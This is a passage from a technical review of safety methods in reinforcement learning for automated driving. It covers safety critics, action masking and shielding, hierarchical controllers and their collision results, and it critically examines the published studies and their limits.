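During training, a single multiplier penalizes actions whose estimated cost exceeds 0.05. The penalty counts only the excess, so actions far below the threshold cannot compensate for dangerous ones. This gives the method some of the benefit of limiting cost in each state without a multiplier network. Because the excess is never negative, the update as written can raise the multiplier but never lower it.

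The method then corrects individual actions. If the policy proposes an action a₀ with an estimated cost above 0.05, the program searches for a nearby action with a lower one by reducing

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert a - a_0\rVert^2 + \lambda_a \max\{Q_c(s,a) - 0.05,\; 0\}$$

where λ_a is a fixed weight. The first term keeps the new action close to the original and the second pushes it toward the region that the critics rate as safe. The search moves the action in small steps and stops when the estimate reaches 0.05 or after 50 steps. Leng and colleagues note that correcting a badly unsafe action could take hundreds of steps, which is why they first train the policy to propose nearly safe ones. If 50 steps are not enough, the search ends without a safe action.

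The policy also has an *attention network*, which learns how much weight to give each surrounding car and handles a changing number of cars in any order. Leng and colleagues tested each version on 500 trips per task and counted leaving the road as a collision.

| Version | Left turn | Straight | Right turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard learner | 20.4% | 14.6% | 12.6% |
| With a multiplier only | 17.4% | 11.6% | 8.8% |
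| With the safety critics and correction | 13.2% | 5.4% | 4.2% |
| With the attention network only | 4.8% | 4.6% | 3.6% |
| With both | 2.8% | 1.6% | 0.4% |

The full method has an average collision rate of 1.6%, compared with 12.6% for the multiplier alone. Much of that difference comes from the attention network, which by itself lowers the average to 4.3%. Adding the safety part lowers it from 4.3% to 1.6%. That is still a large reduction, but the results suggest that a policy has to attend to the relevant cars before a constraint on its actions can reduce collisions much.

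The results are least convincing for the left turn. The safety part reduced collisions there by two percentage points, with a reported spread of 1.2 points for one version and 1.7 for the other. But the share of trips in which the car neither crashed nor arrived within 25 seconds rose from 0 to 1.4%, so the success rate rose only from 95.2% to 95.8%.

Even the best average was about one collision in 60 crossings. The simulated traffic consisted of cars that predicted conflicts two seconds ahead and yielded by priority, with no cyclists or pedestrians.

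### When the safety critic is wrong

The correction step relies on the same learned critics that shaped the policy, so it is not an independent check. If the critics estimate a risk of 0.03 for an action that leads to a crash, the correction never starts. The search can even make matters worse because it tends to find actions that the critics have misjudged, as does a policy that picks the highest of several noisy reward estimates. Taking the higher of two risk estimates helps, but both critics learn from the same driving data and can both be wrong about situations missing from it.

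More training reduces such errors but does not bound them. A multiplier has a similar weakness because it influences the policy during training but does not prevent a bad action on the road.

The same group at Tongji University acknowledges much of this in a later paper, *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026). They write that projecting actions into a safe set relies heavily on accurate risk estimates, and that their risk-averse policy still lacks formal guarantees. They therefore add a filter that uses a model of the vehicle's motion to correct the policy's command before the car carries it out. The filter becomes stricter when the policy's decision is more uncertain. They judge this uncertainty partly by how much several separately trained critics disagree.

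## Checking and replacing unsafe manoeuvres

A run-time check relies on an explicit model of how vehicles move, unlike a learned safety critic. The policy proposes an action, and a program predicts where that action could lead and checks the prediction against the safety constraints. If the action passes, the car carries it out. Otherwise, the car does something else.

Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 30 m/s, 50 m behind a leader at 25 m/s. In the left lane, a car 15 m behind the ego vehicle is approaching at 35 m/s. The high-level policy chooses an action once a second. The test assumes that the leader brakes at 8 m/s² from this moment, while the ego vehicle carries out the action for a second and then brakes equally hard. "Faster" adds 2 m/s during that second, so the ego vehicle would cover 31 m and then need 64 m to stop. The leader stops within 39 m, so the gap has to be at least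 56 m. A lane change requires a gap of 38 m to the car behind, so that it can stop in time, with a reaction time of 0.5 s, if the ego vehicle brakes after moving over.

| Action | Q-value | Gap needed | Gap available | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaneLeft | 8.2 | 38 m | 15 m | unsafe |
| Faster | 7.9 | 56 m | 50 m | unsafe |
| Idle | 7.1 | 47 m | 50 m | safe |
| Slower | 5.0 | 39 m | 50 m | safe |

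*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) defines such a test as a function φ(s, a), which is 1 if the program has verified action a in state s and 0 otherwise. To pass, an action must lead only to safe states, each of which must offer at least one verified action. In the example, that action is hard braking, which remains available after the second is over. The function may reject safe actions, but it must never accept an unsafe one. This requires a model that covers everything real traffic can do and sensor errors that stay within known bounds.

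### Masking, replacement and projection

An *action mask* removes the unsafe actions before the policy chooses. The policy then takes the best of what is left, which is Idle. If the policy assigns probabilities instead of Q-values, the mask sets the unsafe ones to zero and rescales the others:

$$\pi_m(a \mid s) = \frac{\varphi(s,a)\,\pi(a \mid s)}{\sum_{a'} \varphi(s,a')\,\pi(a' \mid s)}$$

If the mask rules out the first two of four actions and rescales the rest, probabilities of 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% become 0, 0, 75% and 25%. The mask has to test every action, which takes little computation for four manoeuvres but is hard for a continuous range of steering angles.

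*Replacement* lets the policy choose first and, if its choice fails the test, substitutes an action known to be safe. With braking as the fixed substitute, the policy proposes LaneLeft and the car carries out Slower. The car is as safe as with the mask, but by the policy's own estimates it gives up 2.1 points of return, because the substitute is chosen without regard to the policy's preferences. Some designs draw the substitute at random from the safe actions, which here selects Idle half the time. A fixed substitute needs less computation, and Krasowski and colleagues consider it the only feasible option when there is no time to compute the full set of safe actions.

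*Projection* looks for the safe action closest to the proposed one:

$$\tilde a = \arg\min_{\hat a}\ \text{dist}(a, \hat a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \varphi(s, \hat a) = 1$$

Projection requires a distance between actions, and nobody can say whether Idle or Slower is closer to LaneLeft, so it suits continuous commands. If the policy asks for an acceleration of 2 m/s² in the example, projection reduces it to about 0.65 m/s², the largest value that passes the test. The correction is small, but it uses up the whole safety margin. If the leader holds its speed, the test a second later requires the ego vehicle to slow down at 1.3 m/s² or more, compared with 0.5 m/s² if it had idled. Krasowski and colleagues saw this effect in their experiments, where a few unsafe proposals in a row could shrink the set of safe actions to almost nothing.

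One common way to state the constraint is a *control barrier function*, which is positive inside the safe set. The program limits how fast the function can decrease, and the limit gets stricter as the function approaches zero. Another way is model predictive control, which searches for a whole sequence of actions that ends in a state where the car can remain safe. Both are hard to apply in traffic. Barrier functions are hard to find when obstacles move, and Krasowski and colleagues know of no straightforward way to include moving obstacles in model predictive control and keep the guarantee.

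Krasowski and colleagues also compared all three ways of changing an action on simulated tasks that involved balancing a pendulum or steadying a small drone moving in a vertical plane. They ran five learning algorithms ten times each. None of the protected learners violated a constraint, while the unprotected ones still did after their training had settled. On the drone task, replacing unsafe actions with random safe ones earned the highest average reward and required the least intervention. With projection, small numerical errors left the optimisation program without a solution, and they advise against this method unless a suitable formulation already exists.

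The ranking may not carry over to driving. Neither task involves other agents, and the mask for continuous actions had to reduce the safe set to a box centred on the full range of actions, which may exclude many safe ones. The survey cites two driving studies that compare masks with projection, with mixed results. In adaptive cruise control, the agent learned slightly faster with a mask. In the other study, the agent reached the goal less often with a mask, possibly because it had only three actions to choose from. A mask seems the natural choice for a short list of manoeuvres, since it is easy to build and keeps the policy's preferences among the safe actions.

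### Shielding and what its proof assumes

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) derive the check from a written rule. The designer states the rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events, and a program builds a *shield* that enforces it.

The program treats the problem as a game in which the environment picks the system's next observation, the system picks an action, and the system loses if it ever breaks the rule. The program computes the *winning region*, the states from which the system can avoid losing, no matter what the environment does. This is the maximal feasible set from earlier, with all other road users playing against the car. The shield permits an action only if every possible next state lies in the winning region.

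In one example, a water tank holds 100 litres, and up to 2 litres flow in each second while the valve is open. Once the valve is opened or closed, it must stay that way for at least three seconds. The shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. At 94 litres the tank has room for 6 more, but three seconds of inflow could fill it.

A *preemptive* shield acts before the policy and restricts it to a list of safe actions, as a mask does. A *post-posed* shield acts after the policy and overrides unsafe choices, so it can protect a policy that was trained without it. If the policy outputs a ranking of actions, the post-posed shield can take the first safe one. In the highway example, a full ranking would lead it to choose Idle, the same result as with a mask. If the ranking contains only LaneLeft and Faster, both unsafe here, the shield has to choose a safe action itself.

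Alshiekh and colleagues prove both safety, meaning that the system never breaks the rule, and *minimum interference*, meaning that the shield forbids an action only if that action could lead to a violation. Both proofs rely on a simplified model of the environment, which must include everything the real environment can do. If a driver does something that the model excludes, the system wins the game by definition, and the shield guarantees nothing from then on.

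Minimum interference also depends on the model. A shield built on worst-case assumptions about other drivers can forbid most overtaking and still satisfy the definition.

In their modest driving test, a simulated car had to circle a block clockwise without touching the walls, with no other traffic. The program built each shield in two seconds. The unshielded learner was still crashing at the end of the simulation, while the shielded one never crashed and learned faster.

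In *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) try to make shields less cautious without weakening the safety proof. One of their examples is a train that must stop before a given point. Its shield allows acceleration only if the train could accelerate until the next decision and still brake in time, much like the highway test above. The brakes may respond more weakly than commanded, so the shield starts with pessimistic bounds and tightens them as it measures how the train responds.

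Suppose a car commands braking at 8 m/s², but the shield can initially rely on only 5 m/s². At 30 m/s, the shield must reserve 90 m for stopping. If measurements raise the guaranteed deceleration to 7 m/s², that distance falls to 64 m. Because the measurements contain random noise, the guarantee holds only with high probability.

Checking actions by simulation can fail completely if the model is wrong. In *Safety Through Permissibility*, Politowicz, Mazumder and Liu (2024) tested a shield that simulates each action with a given model before allowing it. In a lane-keeping task, the simulations kept ending in safe states even when the car was dangerously close to the edge of the road, so the shield allowed the actions.

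### When no action passes

If the car starts in a state with a verified action, and every verified action leads only to states that also have one, then by induction the set of safe actions is never empty. In practice, the set can become empty in several ways.

The test may cover only a short period. If it checks only for collisions within the next second, the car from the earlier example can keep its speed of 20 m/s until it is 20 m from the stationary truck. Full braking still passes the test at that point, but a second later no action does. Politowicz and colleagues describe the same problem using a vehicle that turns too late to overcome its momentum. They attribute the problem to shields in general, which is too broad, because a shield built from the winning region would have made the car brake in time.

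Another road user may also break the model's assumptions. If a car cuts in 10 m ahead, the ego vehicle can lose all its verified actions at once. A rounding error or a lack of time may also keep the program from finding safe actions that exist.

The software needs a rule for these cases, because when every action is masked, the denominator in the formula above is zero and a policy that picks the highest Q-value has no options. A common remedy is to keep the last plan that passed the check. In the highway example, this plan is to brake at 8 m/s² once the current second is over. If no action passes the next check, the car follows the stored plan until it stops or a new action passes. This works well for rounding errors and missed deadlines, because the plan is still valid. After the cut-in, the plan may no longer be valid, because the program verified it for different traffic. Braking then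 reduces the harm but may not prevent a collision. Many systems hand such cases to a separate fallback controller.

### What the check does to learning

If the check is active during training, the car may carry out a different action from the one the policy proposed, such as braking instead of LaneLeft. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four ways to record this.

| Method | Stored action | Stored reward |
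|---|---|---|
| Naive | LaneLeft | reward received for braking |
| Adaption penalty | LaneLeft | the same reward minus a penalty |
| Safe action | Slower | reward received for braking |
| Both | LaneLeft and Slower, separately | with the penalty for LaneLeft, without it for Slower |

From the naive record, the network learns to associate LaneLeft in this state with the outcome of braking. Its Q-value for LaneLeft drifts down from 8.2 towards 5.0, and the policy starts to prefer Idle. This works only because braking is a poor substitute. If the check picks the best safe action each time, LaneLeft ends up with the same value as Idle, and training doesn't discourage the policy from proposing it. The safe-action record correctly describes what the car did, but it barely changes the estimate for LaneLeft, so the policy may keep proposing it.

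A mask avoids the mismatch because the policy never proposes an unsafe action, but the learning rule must be changed to take the maximum over safe next actions only. Otherwise, the program would assign the state in the example a value of 8.2, a return the car can never obtain, instead of 7.1.

In the drone task, the penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions with both replacement and projection, and a constant penalty was enough. Storing the safe action helped projection but hurt replacement. The harm was clearest for an algorithm that assumes its training data comes from its current policy, an assumption that fails once the check substitutes its own actions.

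Alshiekh and colleagues got a different result in a gridworld, a simulated floor of square cells, with a moving opponent. The learner found the best route only when the shield used a ranking of three actions and no penalty. With penalties, it settled on worse routes. The penalties may have discouraged routes close to danger, even when those were the shortest. Designers probably have to test whether a penalty helps in each task. Alshiekh and colleagues say the shield must stay on after training with or without a penalty, because a penalty does not guarantee that the policy stops proposing unsafe actions.

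A policy trained with a shield may come to depend on it. Politowicz and colleagues appear to have observed this in a lane-keeping task in the racing simulator TORCS. The learner received no reward for staying on the road and lost 200 points for leaving it. Of the two shields they compared, their own reversed the steering command if the car was more than halfway from the centre to an edge and tried to steer further toward that edge. The learner then learned from the reversed command. Training converged in 40 episodes, while a learner without a shield struggled to find a solution.

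The other shield followed the design of Alshiekh and colleagues and credited the reward to the action the policy had originally chosen. The resulting policy stayed on the road but often let momentum carry the car very close to the right edge. Politowicz and colleagues believe the policy used the shield as a "crutch" instead of learning the consequences of its actions.

The explanation is plausible, since a policy that never experiences the result of steering off the road has little reason to avoid the edge. But the evidence is weak, because it comes from a recorded test run of the best policy. This learner also had only five steering commands, while the other could steer continuously, which may explain some of the poor control. A more direct test would be to switch the shield off after training and count how often the car leaves the road.

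### Choosing among the safe actions by looking ahead

Idle scored 7.1 in the highway example, but part of that value may come from an expected lane change a second later. If the check blocks the lane change again, Idle was worth less than the policy estimated. When a policy is trained without the check, its Q-values don't account for the check's future interventions.

The predictive safety shield that Jin and colleagues tested in gridworlds recalculates Q-values during the trip. It builds on Dyna-Q, an algorithm that learns a model of its surroundings along with the Q-values and practises in that model between real moves. The shield first checks whether the policy would stay safe for the next N steps, and leaves it alone if so. Otherwise, the shield copies the Q-values for the states within reach and simulates many moves from them, correcting each unsafe move as it would on a real trip. It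 updates the copied values with the results and uses them to pick the next action. Finally, it checks that action and replaces it if it is unsafe.

In one test, new obstacles blocked the route the agent had learned. Without a shield, the agent ran into them. With a shield that replaced every unsafe move with a stop, it halted in front of them and stayed there. With the predictive shield, the agent circled in a loop at N = 0 but found a way around at N = 1. Its routes were on average 6% longer than the best possible ones at N = 1 and 5% longer at N = 2.

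In the second test, a gate on the learned route stayed closed until the third step. The stop-only shield did slightly better here because waiting happened to be the right choice. If the gate had opened much later, the shield would have kept the agent waiting even though a detour was quicker.

In the first test, looking ahead took 1.15 s of computation per step with N = 1 and 1.76 s with N = 2. Both are too slow for a high-level policy that decides once a second, although faster code might help. Moving obstacles are a harder problem. The shield remains safe if its model covers their movements, but Jin and colleagues do not claim that it finds the best route among them. An obstacle that moves one cell per step could be in any of 25 cells after three steps, which is more than half of their largest grid.

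## Placing safety checks in a hierarchy of controllers

A hierarchy has at least two outputs to check, the goal and the control command, while a flat policy has one. The goal also stays in force while the traffic around the car changes. Designers have to decide which level to check, how often, and whether a check may cancel a goal early.

Researchers have mostly built one of two arrangements. Either a learned policy chooses only the goal and an engineered controller drives the car, or both levels are learned and a safety mechanism corrects the output of each.

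### Learned desires above an engineered planner

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016), in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, made an early case for using learning to make driving decisions but not to control the car. They argued that a very low crash rate requires a huge crash penalty, which makes learning extremely noisy.

Suppose a trip ends in a crash with probability p and then scores −r, while every other trip scores between −1 and 1. The penalty lowers the average score by pr, so r has to be well above 1/p to make much difference to the learner. The variance of the score, a measure of how widely single trips scatter around the average, is then roughly

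$$\operatorname{Var}[R] \approx p\,r^2$$

If the probability of a crash is one in a million per trip and the penalty is 10 million points, the penalty lowers the average score by 10 points per trip, which outweighs anything the car could gain by driving recklessly. But the variance is 100 million, which means a standard deviation of 10,000 points. If a training program averages 10,000 trips, there is a 99% chance that none of them includes a crash, and the program will estimate the average penalty as zero. In most of the remaining cases there will be one crash, and the estimate will be 1,000 points per trip, which is a hundred times too high.

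The standard remedy for noisy scores is to subtract a baseline, an estimate of the expected score. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that this doesn't solve the problem, because the baseline is just as hard to estimate. They also point out that if the probability of a crash on each trip is p, a learner needs about 1/p trips to see one crash. For the probability they consider, one in a billion, that is about a billion trips.

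One solution is to take the safety constraints out of the learning problem. A learned function maps the traffic situation to a set of "desires", and a planner that involves no learning turns them into a trajectory. The desires are a target speed, a lateral position in steps of half a lane, and a label for every other car: give way to it, take way from it, or keep clear of its path.

The planner looks for the trajectory of ten points, spaced 0.1 s apart, with the lowest total penalty. It penalizes departures from the desired speed or position and failures to respect a label. If the two cars' paths cross, "give way" means the ego vehicle should reach the crossing point at least 0.5 s after the other car, and "take way" means at least 0.5 s before it. Suppose the ego vehicle would arrive after 0.7 s and the other car after 0.6 s. The ego vehicle would miss the "give way" margin by 0.4 s and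 the "take way" margin by 0.6 s, so the planner would reduce the penalty by slowing down under the first label or speeding up under the second.

The hard constraints are separate from these costs. The planner rejects any trajectory that leaves the road or comes close to another car's predicted position at about the same time. If the learned function sets the goal of taking the right of way from a truck, the planner must still avoid hitting it. Since the reward no longer has to prevent crashes, it can stay between −1 and 1, which removes the noise caused by rare, huge penalties.

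Long episodes are another source of noise. The test case was a double merge, where cars arrive from both sides and some on each side need to cross to the other. Preparing for and completing the merge takes about 25 s, or 250 decisions at ten per second. With ten other cars, each decision has about 413,000 combinations of position and labels, not counting speed.

An *options graph* breaks the driving decision into a series of small choices. The policy first decides whether to change lanes. If it decides to move from lane 2 to lane 3, for example, it picks "go" (aim for lane 3), "push" (aim for the line between the lanes) or "stay" (aim for lane 2). It then chooses whether to speed up or slow down, and labels the other cars one by one. The policy can make the upper choices once a second, and the lower ones can be evaluated in training over two or three seconds. Each method reduces the number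 of decisions that share the credit by about a factor of ten.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues write that the split always ensures functional safety, but the constraints they describe are too weak for that because the planned trajectory lasts only one second. A plan can satisfy the constraints and still leave the car too close to an obstacle to stop, as with the one-second collision check in the previous section. The RSS distance, which the same three authors published a year later, fixes this by reserving room to stop. The constraints also depend on a single predicted trajectory for each car, so if a prediction is wrong, they apply to the wrong positions.

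The paper's lasting value is its argument about rare penalties, as the experiment gives little evidence of how well the design works. The policy first learned to imitate human drivers and then practised in a simulator, where two groups of agents took turns learning for ten rounds. The simulator, planner and driving data were proprietary, and the results are videos. The paper presents the work as a demonstration rather than a reproducible experiment.

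### Why controllers called safe still crash

*A Safe Hierarchical Planning Framework for Complex Driving Scenarios* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2021) reports collision rates for a similar arrangement. Its system, H-CtRL, has nine engineered controllers with reference speeds of 0, 2, 3 and so on up to 9 m/s. A learned policy picks one of them every 1.0 s, and the chosen controller sets steering and acceleration every 0.1 s. The policy is rewarded for progress along the route and penalized if the episode ends early, for instance through a collision or a controller failure.

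The other cars came from INTERACTION, a collection of traffic recorded in several countries. On two maps, a busy intersection and a roundabout, the ego vehicle had to turn left, turn right or go straight within 50 s. Each method ran for 100 episodes per map.

| Method | Intersection: collided | Intersection: completed | Roundabout: collided | Roundabout: completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s controller alone | 7% | 24% | 5% | 17% |
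| 9 m/s controller alone | 59% | 9% | 47% | 22% |
| Random choice of controller | 36% | 17% | 32% | 28% |
| H-CtRL | 10% | 85% | 8% | 91% |

The learned choice is useful. H-CtRL collided slightly more often than the 3 m/s controller at the intersection, but completed three and a half times as many trips. In one left turn, it approached at about 6 m/s, slowed to a stop for the oncoming cars and accelerated through the gap behind them.

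At the intersection, collisions occurred in 36% of episodes when the system chose randomly among its nine low-level controllers and in 10% when a learned policy chose among the same nine. Even 10% is a poor result for a system whose controllers, according to Li and colleagues, guarantee its safety. The difference between the two rates is also hard to reconcile with that claim, because if the controllers guaranteed safety, the choice among them would affect only how long a trip takes. Much of the safety came from the learned policy, for which nobody claims a guarantee.

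The explanation lies in how the controllers handle constraints. All nine use the constrained iterative linear quadratic regulator (CILQR), an optimisation method that starts from a rough trajectory and improves it in repeated passes. On paper the problem has hard constraints, written as g < 0, where g might be the required clearance minus the actual clearance. To solve it quickly, CILQR turns each constraint into a cost. *Real Time Motion Planning Using Constrained Iterative Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2022) uses an exponential:

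$$b = q_1\, e^{\,q_2\, g}$$

The cost b is tiny when the constraint holds by a wide margin and grows steeply near the limit, but it stays finite beyond it. A logarithmic cost would rise to infinity at the limit and be undefined beyond it, so the calculation can break down if a trajectory violates the constraint along the way. *Safe Planning for Self-Driving Via Adaptive Constrained ILQR* (2020) also uses the exponential cost instead, with large weights to make safety dominate the other costs.

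Any finite cost can be outweighed by other costs. Suppose, with made-up weights, that q₁ is 1, q₂ is 2 per metre, and the cost of missing the reference speed is the square of the difference. The ego vehicle is behind traffic moving at 3 m/s, next to a gap that is half a metre too tight. Going through the gap at the reference speed costs e¹, or about 2.7, at each step. Staying behind the traffic costs 1 for a controller with a reference speed of 4 m/s, so it waits, but 36 for a controller with a reference speed of 9 m/s, which goes through the gap.

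Raising q₁ to 20 stops the 9 m/s controller from taking this gap, whose cost is now 54. It would still take a gap that is 20 cm too tight, at a cost of 30. The 4 m/s controller now rejects a gap with half a metre to spare, because its cost is 7.4. *Real-Time Spatial Trajectory Planning for Urban Environments Using Dynamic Optimization* (2023) lists the need to tune such weights, by hand or automatically, among the method's drawbacks. A crash penalty in a reward function creates the same trade-off between safety and progress one level up.

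Li and colleagues report that, with a high reference speed in slow traffic, their CILQR controller tries to pass the cars in front whenever it finds a gap. They also cite a proof that the method converges to a local optimum, which is a trajectory that small changes cannot improve. Such a trajectory can still include a collision.

Some of the collisions may not be the controllers' fault, because the recorded cars follow their recorded paths whatever the ego vehicle does. If the ego vehicle stops where the original traffic kept moving, the car behind drives into it. This probably inflates all the collision rates, though perhaps not equally. Although the 9 m/s controller was the fastest, it neither collided nor finished in 32% of intersection episodes. Li and colleagues do not explain this, but controller failures may account for part of it.

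The larger gap is that Li and colleagues never compared H-CtRL with a policy that had learned to steer and accelerate by itself. Their baselines were two of H-CtRL's own controllers and a random choice among all nine. The experiment therefore shows that a learned choice of speed beats a fixed or random one, but not that placing engineered controllers underneath made the car safer than learned control would have.

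More recent systems of this type add a check between the choice of action and the controller. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* derives a list of safe actions from traffic rules and passes the chosen one to a low-level controller in the driving simulator CARLA. In *Scenario-Based Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Automated Driving Decision Making* (2025), the learned policy picks manoeuvres such as "left lane change" or "hard brake", a separate driving program carries them out, and a shield stops the action if it detects a high risk, such as a collision or leaving the road.

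That study left out scenarios that require a lane change with less than 6.5 s to decide, because the driving program needs that long to complete one. This is reasonable for training, but it removes the urgent cases, where a slow response to a high-level choice would matter most.

### Correcting both levels

Jin and colleagues argue that an engineered low-level controller limits what learning can achieve, and may drift from the intended manoeuvre or respond badly to sudden changes. Two of the systems they tested can be compared fairly directly, because both chose among discrete manoeuvres once a second. One passed its choice to a PID controller, a standard formula that corrects deviations from a target, and the other to a learned controller. In the simulator Highway-Env, the reported collision rates were 0.33% with PID and 0.09% with learned control. On HighD, a dataset of real highway traffic,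 they were 0.20% and 0.08%. But a PID controller only follows its target, so these results are weak evidence against a planner with constraints of its own.

In the multi-timescale method, the goal is a lane and a target point in it. Because the car moves while the goal is in force, the program restates the goal relative to the car's new position every tenth of a second. For example, "change left" becomes "keep lane" once the car has crossed the lane marking.

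A safety mechanism scores the risk of the path at both levels. For a path with n points, the score is

$$K = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} I_j\, \max_k\, \rho_{jk}, \qquad I_j = 1 - e^{\,c\,(j-n)}$$

where ρ is the potential field of car k at point j, and c sets how quickly the weights I fall along the path. The formula uses only the most threatening car at each point, so several distant cars cannot outweigh a close one.

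The weights are more debatable. With ten points and c at 0.5, the weight is 0.99 at the first point, 0.39 at the ninth and zero at the tenth, so under the published formula a car at the end of the path affects the score only through its effect on earlier points. Weighting near points more heavily makes sense for a control command that lasts a tenth of a second. It is harder to justify for a lane choice that may last a full second and whose danger may lie at the far end of the path.

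If the proposed goal's score reaches a threshold, the mechanism replaces the goal. It scores every lane option, discards those at or above the threshold and picks the remaining one with the highest action value. Suppose the threshold is 0.3 and the left lane has the highest action value but scores 0.5. If staying in lane scores 0.2 and the right lane 0.1, the mechanism picks whichever of those two has the higher action value. If every option scores at or above the threshold, it picks the option with the lowest score.

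This mechanism replaces unsafe goals in the same way that an ordinary safety layer replaces unsafe actions, but it is limited to the one target point that the policy proposes for each lane. If the point proposed for the current lane is too far ahead, the mechanism does not try a nearer one.

A goal can also pass a check and still be dangerous to pursue. *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which covers hierarchical learning in general rather than driving, gives the example of a subgoal behind an obstacle. The location is safe, but the low-level policy must get around the obstacle to reach it. Scoring the path, as Jin and colleagues do, catches more of these cases than scoring the destination alone, but it assumes that the low-level policy will stay on the path. The 2026 method also trains a high-level critic on the costs incurred while pursuing each subgoal,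 so that poor execution counts against the subgoal.

The low-level correction deals with risk that appears during execution. When the score reaches the threshold, an engineered driver model proposes an alternative command. The Intelligent Driver Model, a common formula for keeping distance, supplies the acceleration, and the Stanley algorithm, a formula for following a path, supplies the steering. The mechanism then picks the command with the highest learned action value from the range between the two proposals:

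$$\tilde a = \arg\max_{a \,\in\, [a_{\text{learned}},\; a_{\text{cautious}}]} Q(s,a)$$

If the learned policy outputs an acceleration of 1 m/s² and the driver model outputs a braking rate of 2 m/s², the car may hold its speed.

The range includes the learned command, so if the value network rates that command highest, the correction changes nothing, even though the alarm has gone off. Nothing requires the chosen command to be safe. Because the reward penalizes risk, a well-trained network should rate cautious commands higher in such moments, but a network that evaluates the situation incorrectly will also evaluate the correction incorrectly. The low-level commands also limit braking to 3 m/s², at which a car needs 67 m to stop from 20 m/s, compared with 25 m at 8 m/s².

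### Danger while a goal is still binding

A safety check on a goal applies only at the moment of the check, but the goal can last much longer. Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 20 m/s when it receives a new goal, and the car ahead brakes hard 0.2 s later. If goals change once a second and the low-level controller only tracks them, the ego vehicle continues for another 0.8 s, or 16 m, before it can respond.

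In the safe-distance formula, this delay has the same effect as reaction time. The designer can allow for it by assuming the worst case when the choice is made, as the highway test in the previous section does. At 20 m/s, this allowance adds 20 m to every gap the car needs, while a check that runs every tenth of a second adds only 2 m. The slower check can be just as safe, but in dense traffic the car will rarely find a gap it may enter.

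H-CtRL is an intermediate case. Its low-level controller replans every tenth of a second, so it can brake for a new hazard at any time. However, the learned policy can switch controllers only once per second. If it has just picked the 9 m/s controller, the car has to respond to the hazard using that controller's cost function, which penalizes slowing down.

A fast check on the control command has the opposite weakness, because it can change how the car pursues a goal but not the goal itself. In the design by Jin and colleagues, even the cautious driver model steers along the path to the current target. If another car starts moving into the same gap, the correction may slow the ego vehicle but leave it steering toward the gap.

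Early termination addresses this. Normally a goal ends after a set number of low-level steps or when the car commits a violation. Jin and colleagues add a third condition, which is true when

$$\eta K^{\text{low}}_{\text{now}} \ge K_{\text{limit}} \quad \text{and} \quad \eta K^{\text{high}}_{\text{start}} < K_{\text{limit}}$$

K labelled "low" is the risk score at the current low-level step, and K labelled "high" is the score of the goal that the policy proposed at the start. The factor η rises during training so that the mechanism intervenes little at first and does not make the policy overly cautious. When the condition is met, a goal that looked safe when chosen has become risky, and the high-level policy immediately chooses again. In the example with two cars heading for one gap, if the score crosses the limit 0.3 s after the choice, the ego vehicle can get a new lane goal then instead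 of 0.7 s later.

Under the second half of the condition, if the policy's proposal was already too risky at the start, the goal that replaced it cannot end early because of risk. This probably keeps the system from choosing again every tenth of a second while the risk stays high, which would make the car switch back and forth between lanes. But it also means that the goals that most need supervision get the least. If no lane was below the limit and the mechanism chose the least risky one, the car is committed to that lane until the time runs out, unless it crashes or leaves the road first. During that time, only the correction of the control command can respond to new danger.

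Ending a goal early can be hazardous. A car that is halfway into the next lane may be unable to move back safely, because another driver may have closed the gap it left. The new goal must therefore be safe to pursue from the car's current position, which is one reason to run the full check again instead of returning to the previous goal. The lane-change option described at the start of the report takes a simpler approach, repeating its safety check at every step and ending whenever the check fails. This also covers replaced goals, but it interrupts more manoeuvres.

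### The effect of the combined mechanism

Jin and colleagues trained their hierarchy with and without the safety mechanism, running 2,000 simulated episodes for each of five random seeds. They tested both versions and a flat policy trained by proximal policy optimization (PPO). Each test consisted of 100 episodes of up to 100 s.

| Version | Highway-Env: collision rate | Speed | Lane changes per episode | HighD: collision rate | Speed | Lane changes per episode |
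|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat policy (PPO) | 0.01% | 8.9 m/s | 1.1 | 0.02% | 10.2 m/s | 0.7 |
| Hierarchy without mechanism | 0.07% | 12.7 m/s | 8.2 | 0.05% | 16.2 m/s | 7.4 |
| Hierarchy with mechanism | 0.03% | 12.6 m/s | 8.0 | 0.02% | 16.1 m/s | 7.1 |

The reported collision rate fell by more than half in both settings, and the car hardly slowed down. This is encouraging because many safety layers reduce collisions mainly by making the car drive less. The flat policy's low collision rates again come from slow driving and few lane changes.

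The missing denominator still leaves the statistical weight of these rates uncertain, and other safety measures barely changed. In Highway-Env, adding the mechanism raised the average time to collision in the target lane from 9.14 to 9.36 s but lowered it in the current lane from 9.15 to 9.03 s. Jin and colleagues say their full method had the highest values for both lanes, but in the current lane the version without the mechanism and the flat policy both scored higher. All these differences are small compared with the spread of more than a second within each version.

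The comparison also mixes the mechanism's effect on training with its effect during driving. The versions were trained separately, so the one with the mechanism learned from corrected actions and was also corrected while driving. Its policy may have become better at choosing goals. Switching the mechanism off in the trained system would show how much of the improvement remains without it.

The results also don't show how much each of the three corrections contributed, because Jin and colleagues turned them on and off together. Replacing goals may account for nearly all of the improvement and early termination for almost none, or the reverse. To find out, researchers would have to remove one correction at a time and test each version on hazards that begin partway through a goal, such as a car that cuts in front 0.2 s after the high-level policy chooses the goal.

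## Fallback controllers and the rule for switching to them

The safety mechanisms inside a hierarchy adjust individual goals and commands, often using learned values to choose replacements, whereas a fallback controller takes over the driving. This helps only if the controller takes over while there is still enough time and space to avoid danger, so the switching rule matters as much as the controller.

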